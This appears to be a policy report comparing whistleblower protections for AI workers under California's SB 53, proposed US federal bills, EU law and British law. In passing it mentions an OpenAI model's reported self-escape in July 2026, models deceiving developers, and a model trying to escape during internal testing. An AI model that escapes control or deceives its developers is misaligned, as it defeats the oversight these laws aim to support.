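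It is still unclear who asked for the narrower scope. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said AI companies had pressed Senator Scott Wiener's office over trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Wiener said he could not recall the details. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the narrower scope concerning.

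The outlet is right that many workers lost protection for warning about dangers that break no law. But it is wrong to say that most reports qualify only after someone has been hurt. It appears to have based this claim on the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve past harm. That list helps define which employees are covered, not which dangers they may report.

LawAI gives the best answer to the criticism that the protections are illusory, although it considers the whistleblower provisions only a partial success. It argues that SB 53 greatly increased the number of safety problems that count as violations of law, which any employee can report under section 1102.5. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework, misleads the public about it, fails to report an incident or leaves required information out of a transparency report. Before 2026, an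 engineer who knew of such a failure had to identify some other law the company was breaking to use section 1102.5.

This helps more when the company has made specific commitments. An employee can recognise when managers skip a test that the company's framework requires before each release, but almost nothing would clearly violate a promise to take "appropriate measures".

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Four advocacy groups are suing over the alleged escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If nobody was hurt and the damage fell short of a catastrophe, an event like that would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the company could withhold it from the state without breaking the reporting rule, and an employee would need to find a different violation.

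So the protections are meaningful for employees who can point to a broken duty, but weak for most who can point only to a danger. The amendments caused this weakness, and the new disclosure duties only partly make up for it.

Other critics think SB 53 went too far. *More on SB 53*, a Substack essay, argues that its whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant general protections. Bores made a similar point about existing law, but it is much stronger in New York, where Section 740 already covered dangers that break no law. California's Section 1102.5 did not cover them, so the second tier of SB 53 filled a gap, at least for the people it includes.

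### What has happened since January 2026

There seems to be no public record of a retaliation claim or an enforcement action under SB 53's whistleblower chapter. There is also no official count of reports. The Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027.

Even then, a low number will be hard to interpret. The Attorney General will count only the covered employees' reports that he has reviewed. That leaves out anonymous reports inside companies, and probably also warnings sent straight to federal agencies and violations other employees reported under section 1102.5. Zero reports could mean that companies are behaving well, fixing problems internally, or employing staff who are afraid to report.

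OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is the best-known dispute since SB 53 took effect, but it may never test the law. The three would probably have been covered employees because of their safety work, but SB 53's permitted recipients do not include METR, the outside evaluator that Tomek Korbak had been in contact with.

It is also uncertain what officials would do with a good report. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where a company has broken no law, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. A covered employee could therefore report a risk properly and keep her job, and the company could still release the model.

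*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats much of the law's implementation as unsettled. California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be, how to sort information about incidents and which companies the law should cover. These decisions also affect whistleblowers. For example, if officials require detailed frameworks, employees will find it easier to tell when a company has broken its own.

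As of 26 January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and it considered only OpenAI large. That list is out of date. xAI now belongs to SpaceX and is almost certainly large too, because the revenue test includes affiliates. McDonald Hopkins expects Illinois's law, which uses the same thresholds, to affect Anthropic and Google as well.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has crossed the threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. The threshold also measures computing power rather than danger, so a company that trains models efficiently could build a hazardous one and stay below it. California's whistleblower chapter reduces this problem a little, because once a company has trained one model above the threshold, its covered employees can also report catastrophic risks from its smaller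 foundation models. Illinois limits the equivalent rule to models above the threshold.

Workers in Illinois will find it easier to learn whether their employer is a large developer. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. In California, the Department of Technology has until January 2027 to recommend whether legislators should change that state's definitions.

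## What would a federal AI whistleblower law change?

Congress could give AI workers in every state the same minimum whistleblower protection. Currently, workers in New York are protected if they warn the government about an AI model that is dangerous but lawful. Workers in California are protected only if they work on safety and the danger is catastrophic, and those in most other states would have to identify a violation of law. Congress has had three proposals to consider since May 2025: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a section of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. None appears to have become law.

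### Which reports the 2025 bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work. It would protect recruiters and safety researchers equally. Because it has no revenue or computing threshold, it would apply to a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as to a frontier developer.

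The bill protects a worker who reports any of these things, or who reasonably believes that she is doing so:

1. A violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI.
2. A "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
3. A security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means.

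The second item would make the biggest difference, because it covers dangers that break no law. The employee in the cyberattack example would have a good claim under it in any state. The company released the model after its own evaluators had predicted the damage, which is strong evidence that it had not responded appropriately.

The third item would help an engineer who finds that outsiders could copy a model, because she would not have to show that anyone would be hurt. It fits less well when a model escapes by itself, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, because the definition of a security lapse requires that a person could acquire the technology. An employee who had foreseen that escape would probably have had to describe it as a danger to the public.

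The bill defines AI broadly but excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. Companies now build their largest models into office software, so an employer might argue that this exclusion covers a worker's report about the underlying model.

The worker could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, without telling the employer first. She could also report to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list leaves out journalists and private evaluators, so the bill would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak's communications with METR, which he says OpenAI fired him for.

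The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it might not protect a worker whose warning contains trade secrets. Existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies to reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill defines a neglected danger as an "AI violation" but does not make the neglect illegal, so a company could argue that the immunity does not apply and that the disclosure was unlawful.

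### From a complaint to a remedy

A worker who suffers retaliation would have to complain to the Labor Department before she could go to court. The complaint would follow a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers, which gives her 90 days to file. The bill's time limits for a later lawsuit are between three and ten years, and a worker who noticed only those could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

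The burden of proof would be the same as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so a worker would only have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. If the Department of Labor had not issued a final decision on her complaint within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

A worker who wins would be entitled to her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. How much this is worth to an AI researcher depends on whether "back pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity.

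Suppose half of an engineer's pay is equity and she is out of work for two years. She loses $1,114,000, of which $557,000 is salary. If a court counts only the salary, doubling it gives her $1,114,000, which only replaces what she lost. If the court counts the equity too, she receives $2,228,000. An engineer who quickly found another job would get much less, because courts normally subtract what a worker has earned elsewhere. She might still have lost years of unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They note that courts have sometimes treated lost shares as recoverable, but that one recently held that stock options are not wages.

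Under the bill, a worker's rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract". An employer could not make her go through arbitration before seeking relief, or use a nondisclosure agreement to defeat her claim.

The bill has no savings clause preserving workers' rights under other laws, and no clause displacing those rights. A California worker could therefore probably bring both a federal claim and a claim under section 1102.5 over the same dismissal. An employer could dispute this, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question.

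### What the bill leaves out

The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports the bill but wants it amended. In their July 2026 analysis, Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to "failure to appropriately respond". They call the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to interpret it. A worker would have to address both the danger and the company's response to it, and the company could point to a cosmetic measure as proof that it had responded.

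They somewhat overstate the burden, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief on both points. But the phrase does create a timing problem. An engineer who discovers a danger on Monday and tells an agency on Tuesday has given the company almost no time to respond, so she might have to wait before she could safely report it, even if the release was on Wednesday. Deleting the phrase would leave the standard that has protected federal employees for decades.

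The bill also omits people who test a model for an outside organisation that the developer does not pay. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite Sarbanes-Oxley, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it covered contractors' employees. Congress could avoid a similar delay by naming evaluators in the AI law from the start.

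The bill also does not cover reports of state-law violations. This matters little in California, where section 1102.5 already covers them, but it could matter to an engineer in a state with weaker protections who learns that her employer has broken California's SB 53. The bill does not protect workers who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague make a report, either.

The bill also leaves some deterrents to speaking up in place. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work for up to two years if they make a credible showing of retaliation, renewable while their case is pending. They also want to ban contracts that discourage reporting, because the bill only stops companies from enforcing such contracts against workers who have already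 spoken.

The bill contains no fines for employers. Gitau and colleagues suggest a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be up to $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum. A penalty of that size would be much more likely to change what employers do.

The proposed criminal penalties are harder to defend. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial danger, as would be true in many AI cases. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, but some managers might still be afraid to dismiss anyone who had made a report, even a worker who performed badly.

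Gitau and colleagues also recommend court orders to stop retaliation while a case continues, and a presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a report. California already has such a presumption. The airline procedure partly meets the first recommendation, because it lets the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement when an investigation finds reasonable cause.

They would also protect a worker who goes public after other channels have failed, when danger is imminent, or when reporting would be futile. They concede that direct protection for public disclosure would be new in the United States. This protection would come close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories requested, but would still exclude classified information.

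Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, identifies two more omissions. The bill offers no cash awards, which Congress has usually created only alongside broad rules for an industry. It also does not cover a company's breach of its own safety procedures. Luskin's example is OpenAI's reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. A worker could cite a skipped test as evidence that the company neglected a danger, but she would still have to identify the danger.

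### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress passes a version of that act every year, so the amendment had a better chance of reaching a vote than a separate bill.

Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees. This is an advantage over California's law but not over the 2025 bill, which also covers both groups. The amendment's main value is that it could secure similar rights sooner. It may not become law even if senators support it, because House and Senate negotiators can remove provisions before the final vote.

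### Danger reports in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their discussion draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte had introduced in the House, among the bills the draft incorporates. The draft copies the bill's coverage of contractors, complaint procedure, double back pay and ban on waivers. But its definition of an AI violation includes only violations of federal law, and it omits the bill's passages on neglected dangers and security lapses.

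Section 113 would protect reports of AI-related violations of any federal law, including wire fraud committed by lying to customers about a model's safety. The official summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, is too narrow when it describes the section as protecting reports of "a violation of federal AI law".

The summary may also omit a more important protection. Section 113 of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the statute on federal employees. One of those paragraphs supplies the "substantial and specific danger" standard. An engineer at a private AI company could therefore argue that the draft protects danger reports after all, by referring to that paragraph.

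Her employer would reply that the paragraphs protect only government workers, so a private employee cannot make a disclosure "under" them. But section 113 regulates employers who pay people for work in commerce, and the reference would have almost no purpose if it did not apply to their staff. The engineer seems to have the better argument, but a worker should not have to risk her career on it.

If she is right, the draft would be broader than the 2025 bill in some ways. The statute on federal employees protects reports of a violation of any law, which Gitau and colleagues read as including state law. It also protects people who help a colleague to report or who refuse to break the law, and it does not require a failure to respond. If her employer is right, the draft would give her no federal protection for warning about a lawful danger. The sponsors could resolve this by writing the danger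 standard into the definition.

The table compares both federal texts with the law that a worker in California has now.

| | California today | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | All for violations; frontier developers for lawful dangers | Any business | Any business |
| Contractors | Mostly excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Violations of law | Federal and state | Federal | Federal, perhaps also state |
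| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks, reported by covered employees | Substantial and specific, if the employer failed to respond appropriately | Perhaps substantial and specific |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers | Not required | Not required |
| Lost pay | Probably recoverable | Doubled | Doubled |
| The employee in the cyberattack example | Probably protected, for reporting the false test results | Probably protected, for reporting the danger | Probably protected if the false results amounted to fraud; otherwise uncertain |

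The draft would also require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Section 113 would clearly protect an employee who reported a breach of these new duties, because the breach would be a federal violation. The duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they expired, section 113 would remain in force, but workers would have fewer violations to report.

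### What preemption would do to California's law

The draft would also preempt some state AI laws, meaning states could not enforce them. The clause would last three years and cover any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A broader attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

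The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before making it available. This includes choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The clause leaves in place generally applicable laws, state common-law remedies, and rules on anything that happens after a model is made available.

The Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois to be among the laws most affected. SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and pre-release assessments look like regulation of AI development, but its whistleblower chapter is harder to classify.

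One reading is that the act would preempt the chapter too. The chapter applies only to companies that train very large models, and a covered employee's report will often concern a model still in development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the draft says that the act would "federalize" SB 53 and specifically mentions whistleblower standards. The draft uses the same word in the heading of its preemption section, so the sponsors seem to have expected federal whistleblower rules to replace California's.

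On the other reading, the chapter regulates employment. Firing a researcher is not training or testing a model, and the draft's definition of development doesn't mention how a company treats its staff. The sponsors' explanation also says that labour and workplace protections would survive. But it lists them as examples of generally applicable laws, and California's chapter may not count as one because it applies to only a handful of companies.

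The wording of the clause seems to favour keeping the state chapter in force, while the sponsors' stated aim favours overriding it. A court might also let the chapter protect some reports and not others, depending on when they were made. A researcher could then have state protection for warning about a model the day after its release but not the day before, when the warning would be most useful.

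Section 1102.5 is much safer. It protects employees in every California industry and does not mention AI models, so it is a law of general applicability. A court could hardly treat it as specifically regulating AI development just because an AI company had violated it. The same reasoning would preserve New York's Labor Law 740 and the main protections of Illinois's Whistleblower Act. The clause on common law would also preserve claims for dismissal that violates public policy.

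If SB 53's disclosure duties disappeared, Californians could no longer report breaches of them under section 1102.5. But that section also covers federal violations, so employees could use it to report breaches of the new federal duties. Californians could, however, lose protection for reporting dangers that break no law. If a court held that the draft displaced California's chapter and also rejected the argument based on the federal employees' statute, a San Francisco safety researcher would have only the protection she had before 2026 for those reports. A New Yorker would lose almost nothing, because New York protects danger reports under a general law.

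### Where the proposals stand

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce the same day. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no votes in either chamber, and neither version appears to have left committee. The defence-bill amendment was still under consideration in August 2026, but its status since then is unclear.

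Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act for comment but did not formally introduce it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, DLA Piper reports. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as the main AI safety bill before Congress. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

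The official *Section-by-Section Summary* of that bill (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower section. The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's and covers state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. California's ban on retaliation does not obviously fall into any of those categories, so it would probably remain in force.

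The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a warning by suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the person who reports such a risk but give nobody new power to stop it. A researcher who discovered an imminent danger would need this protection to report it safely, and the government would need the FRONTIER Act to suspend the model.

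Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them and repeat the committee stage, but they could correct the drafting first.

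## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom handle AI disclosures?

The European Union and the United Kingdom protect AI workers mainly through whistleblower laws that cover almost every industry. The EU has linked its whistleblower law to its AI rules, while the UK has no comparable AI statute. Both systems matter to the largest developers because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and several American AI companies employ people in EU countries.

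### How the AI Act borrows a general law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relies almost entirely on the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive for its whistleblower rules. Under Article 87, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). A worker who reports a breach of the AI Act therefore has the same rights as one who reports unsafe food or money laundering.

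A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, so the worker relies on national law, such as French or Irish law, and sues in a national court. The worker could have problems in a country whose law lists the covered EU rules by name and does not yet mention the AI Act. A court should probably protect the worker anyway, because Article 87 of the Act is part of a regulation, which applies directly.

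The directive covers nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees and people who work for contractors or suppliers. Protection continues after the job ends, which is probably why OpenAI's policy includes former employees only in its EU appendix. Job applicants qualify if they learned of the breach during recruitment. The directive also forbids retaliation against people who help a worker report, and against colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish instead.

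This list is not exhaustive, so an evaluator who tests a model under an unpaid partnership could qualify for protection in the EU, even though the US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover them.

The main restriction is geographical. According to the Future of Life Institute, the directive protects people whose professional relationship with the company is governed by EU law. An engineer employed in San Francisco under a California contract would not qualify, even if the company sold its models in every EU country.

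### Reporting to the company, the authorities and the public

A worker may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority without losing protection. Governments must encourage internal reporting where it could work without a risk of retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the worker within about three months what they have done about it.

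The directive also protects some workers who go public, which US law rarely does. A worker is protected if she reported to the authorities and they failed to take appropriate action in time. She is also protected if she goes public without reporting to them first, provided she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to them would expose her to retaliation.

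Suppose an engineer in Dublin learns on Monday that her company will release a model on Wednesday without the safeguards that stop it from attacking hospitals. If the release would breach the AI Act, she could probably tell a newspaper on Tuesday and keep her protection. The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to promise something similar voluntarily. Her protection still depends partly on national law. According to the Future of Life Institute, member states have implemented the option of public disclosure differently and often allow it only as a last resort.

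### Proof, contracts and existing rights

Under the directive, a worker who goes to court only has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves that it had good reasons for what it did. In California, the worker first has to produce evidence linking her report to the dismissal, such as emails in which managers discussed it.

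Contracts cannot take these rights away. A worker who breaks a nondisclosure agreement or discloses a trade secret is not liable if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

Article 25 of the directive also allows member states to protect workers more generously than the directive requires. It further provides that implementing the directive shall "under no circumstances constitute grounds for a reduction" in existing protection in the areas it covers. This second provision is often called a non-regression or non-reduction rule.

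Since 2014, Irish law has protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Irish legislators kept that protection when they implemented the EU Whistleblower Directive in 2022.

The non-reduction rule is addressed to governments and restricts how they implement the directive, whereas a worker can cite the savings clause in California's SB 53 in court against her employer. The rule does not stop a government from reducing protection later for an unrelated reason. The directive also preserves workers' rights to consult their unions and the right of unions and employers to make collective agreements.

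### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to those companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

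eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* sets out the timetable. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it has the power to handle the case. It then reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that those complaints are not anonymous.

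For about eight months, the tool gave workers a way to report breaches of the AI Act but no remedy if their employer retaliated. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning to workers that there was "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer" if they broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach. Some reports may still have been protected, because the directive already covered breaches of data protection and product safety law. But a worker who knew only that her company had broken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, had to rely on anonymity.

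That changed on 2 August 2026, when Article 87 took effect. The AI Office also gained the power that day to demand documents, test a model, fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the model's withdrawal from the EU market. A good report can therefore lead to action against the company, whereas no California official has a clear mandate to stop a dangerous but lawful release.

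Some people can use the tool even though the directive does not protect them. An engineer in San Francisco can use it because she works for a provider, but she has no EU employment rights. California's section 1102.5 probably would not help, since it covers violations of American law. She would be safer if the same facts also showed a breach of SB 53 and she reported it to a US agency as well.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

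The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which does not seem to have changed the whistleblower rules. A METR guide updated the day after the amendments came into force still describes the directive's protection against retaliation as enforceable for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law.

The amendments did affect what workers can report. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that they postpone the obligations for high-risk AI systems, including software for choosing job applicants. Until those obligations apply, a worker who finds bias in such software will have trouble showing that the company has breached them, and may have to identify a breach of data protection law instead. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, so workers will be able to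 report breaches of that ban.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office* reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. A worker with concerns about a company's chatbot and the model behind it can therefore report both to the AI Office.

### Dangers that breach no EU law

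The directive protects reports of breaches, so a report of a serious danger is protected only if it also concerns a breach. This is less of a problem than it would be in most of the United States because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. A company that releases a dangerous model with safeguards its own staff consider weak may well have breached that duty.

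The employee in the cyberattack example would therefore have a good claim in the EU, based on both the inadequate safeguards and the misdescribed tests. The EU sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Its rules also cover more companies, because they generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under the directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule is a breach even if it is technically lawful.

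Some dangers fall outside the EU's whistleblower protections. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a researcher who sees a model trying to escape during internal testing may have no breach to report, even though that could be the best time to warn someone. The Act also excludes military systems, and the directive does not override national rules on classified information.

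National law can fill these gaps. Ireland's protection for reports of danger would cover some of them, and France protects people who report a threat or harm to the public interest. A researcher in Paris could therefore have a claim that a researcher in a country with only the directive's minimum protections would lack. New York and California differ in a similar way, but in Europe the directive guarantees both researchers some protection for reporting breaches.

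### Britain's law on dangers

Britain's whistleblowing law has covered disclosures about dangers from the start. *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998* (2025), a reform letter hosted by the whistleblowing charity Protect, cites disasters such as the Clapham rail crash, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. According to the letter, staff had been afraid to raise safety concerns in each case.

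Parliament responded with the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblowing sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996 instead of setting up a separate system. The 1996 Act also governs unfair dismissal. The whistleblowing law applies in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has its own version.

The matters a worker may report under Section 43B include crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, damage to the environment and danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of these matters and that disclosing it is in the public interest. She does not have to name a law that the company broke, estimate the number of victims or explain exactly how the model would cause the harm.

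This is close to the recommendation in AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that AI laws cover dangers to the public "independent of pathway". AIWI would also include dangers to national security, which section 43B does not mention. British law also voids a contract to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. A safety engineer in London can therefore warn her employer about a lawful but dangerous release, even if her nondisclosure agreement forbids it.

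The British law protects fewer people than the directive. It covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not job applicants, genuinely independent freelancers or people who help someone else report.

### Who receives an AI safety report in Britain?

The Act makes it easiest to report to the employer or to a "prescribed person", an organisation that the government has designated for particular subjects. The government does not appear to have designated one for the safety of advanced AI. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a government-commissioned study, records complaints that the technology sector has no specific prescribed person. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about personal data and Ofcom about online safety, but neither is responsible for deciding whether a model could help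 someone attack a power grid.

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has the right expertise, but it is part of a government department and does not seem to be a prescribed person. *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, a petition published by Parallel Parliament, calls for it to have a legal mandate and the authority to block dangerous models before release.

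A worker can still report to the institute, but she has to meet stricter conditions. She would normally need to have told her employer first, or to have reasonable grounds to expect retaliation or a cover-up if she did. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that it was reasonable to report to the institute. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

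The same route can cover reports to a journalist or a private evaluator. A London researcher dismissed for warning METR about a danger could therefore make an argument that is probably unavailable to Tomek Korbak in California. But the researcher could not be sure of winning, because a tribunal would not judge whether the disclosure was reasonable until after the dismissal.

### Claims in the employment tribunal

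A worker who suffers retaliation can bring a claim in an employment tribunal. Compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal has no upper limit, which matters for AI workers with a lot of equity. Osborne Clarke reports that the deadline for most tribunal claims rose from three months to six for events on or after 1 October 2026.

The British test for dismissal is demanding because the report must be the only or main reason. If OpenAI had dismissed its safety executive partly over the discrimination complaint and partly for opposing a launch, she might still win in California, but she would lose in Britain if the tribunal decided that the complaint was the main reason.

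When an employer punishes a worker without dismissing them, the Act requires the employer to show why it acted. WhistleblowersUK's *The Office of the Whistleblower* (2026) therefore somewhat oversimplifies when it criticises the law for making workers prove that whistleblowing caused the retaliation.

About 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed at a hearing, and legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds, according to Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of the government study. The success rate leaves out workers who settle, as do the Labor Department's figures in the United States.

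The number of claims has nevertheless risen sharply. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) found that experts disagree about whether the cause is greater confidence in speaking up, worse corporate governance or AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the law is working.

### The government's review

The government commissioned the Grant Thornton study in 2023 and published it in July 2025. The researchers reviewed 67 publications, interviewed 35 people and ran six focus groups. Most of the whistleblowers they interviewed felt that their employers had victimised them. Prescribed persons generally could not protect workers from retaliation, which surprised some whistleblowers.

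Grant Thornton did not reach an overall conclusion on whether the law works. The researchers warned that their evidence came largely from people with bad experiences, since workers whose employers listened are hard to find. They also used an AI model to extract information from tribunal judgments, but discarded the results because they were too inaccurate. The study therefore identifies plausible weaknesses in the law but does not show how common they are.

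Kate Dearden, the responsible minister, accepted in a November 2025 answer that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended" (Parallel Parliament, *Disclosure of Information*, 2025). The government opened a consultation on 12 October 2026 that runs until 8 January 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026).

Under UK proposals summarised by Osborne Clarke, employers with 50 or more staff might have to maintain a whistleblowing procedure and follow up reports, as they already must in the EU. Workers who report to a prescribed person might no longer need to believe that their information is substantially true to be protected. An employee who says she was dismissed for whistleblowing would have 14 days, up from seven, to ask the tribunal for temporary relief until the case is decided.

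The government is also asking whether the list of wrongdoing adequately covers AI risks. Most risks to life already fit under health and safety. A model that could cause huge financial losses or manipulate an election might not be covered unless the company had broken a legal obligation. Parliament recently added sexual harassment to section 43B to make clear that workers could report it, and it could do the same for AI risks.

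Another proposal would let the Serious Fraud Office pay people for information about serious fraud, bribery or corruption. Some lawyers object that this would invite doubts about a witness's motives (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *'Moral hazard'*). The rewards would be a share of the company's fine or penalty, so they would do little for an AI researcher whose warning did not concern an economic crime.

### An independent Office of the Whistleblower

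The most serious criticism of the British system is that it treats a warning about danger as an employment dispute. A tribunal can compensate a dismissed engineer, but it cannot order the company to withdraw the model she warned about. In Parallel Parliament's record of the *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Debate*, one MP complained that the law "rarely—if ever—leads to any wider investigation" of what the worker reported.

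| | EU directive and AI Act | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What a worker may report | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Lawbreaking, or danger to anyone's health or safety |
| Official recipient for advanced AI | AI Office | None specifically designated |
| Proof after a dismissal | Employer must justify it | The report must be the main reason |
| Who must follow up the report | The company and the authority | Nobody, under the whistleblowing law itself |
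| The employee in the cyberattack example | Probably protected | Probably protected if the agency was prescribed for the subject; otherwise stricter conditions apply |

Campaigners have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower that would investigate both the danger a worker reports and any retaliation against the worker. In December 2024, the Labour MP Gareth Snell introduced the latest bill to create one, drafted by WhistleblowersUK. The office would set standards for handling reports, direct investigations and order redress for workers. It would normally refer a report to the relevant regulator and monitor what happened, but could investigate directly where no suitable regulator existed. The power to investigate directly would be useful for AI, although the office would need technical staff or help from the AI Security Institute.

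The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill 2024-26* confirms. Mondaq's *A wind of change is blowing* lists five earlier reform bills since 2020 that also failed. Some of these, including UK Parliament's *Whistleblowing Bill* from the 2023–24 session, would have gone further and repealed the 1998 Act. Snell's bill would have kept the tribunal as an alternative, so a worker who distrusted the new office could still have sued her employer.

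The critics are right that the danger is neglected, but employment law is only partly to blame. California's protections are also in its labour code, and the EU directive gives workers similar employment rights. The EU does better because authorities must follow up reports and the AI Office can act against the company. Britain could add this duty and this power while keeping a worker's right to go to a tribunal. However, the consultation's main new duty to follow up reports would fall on employers, who may be the people ignoring the danger.

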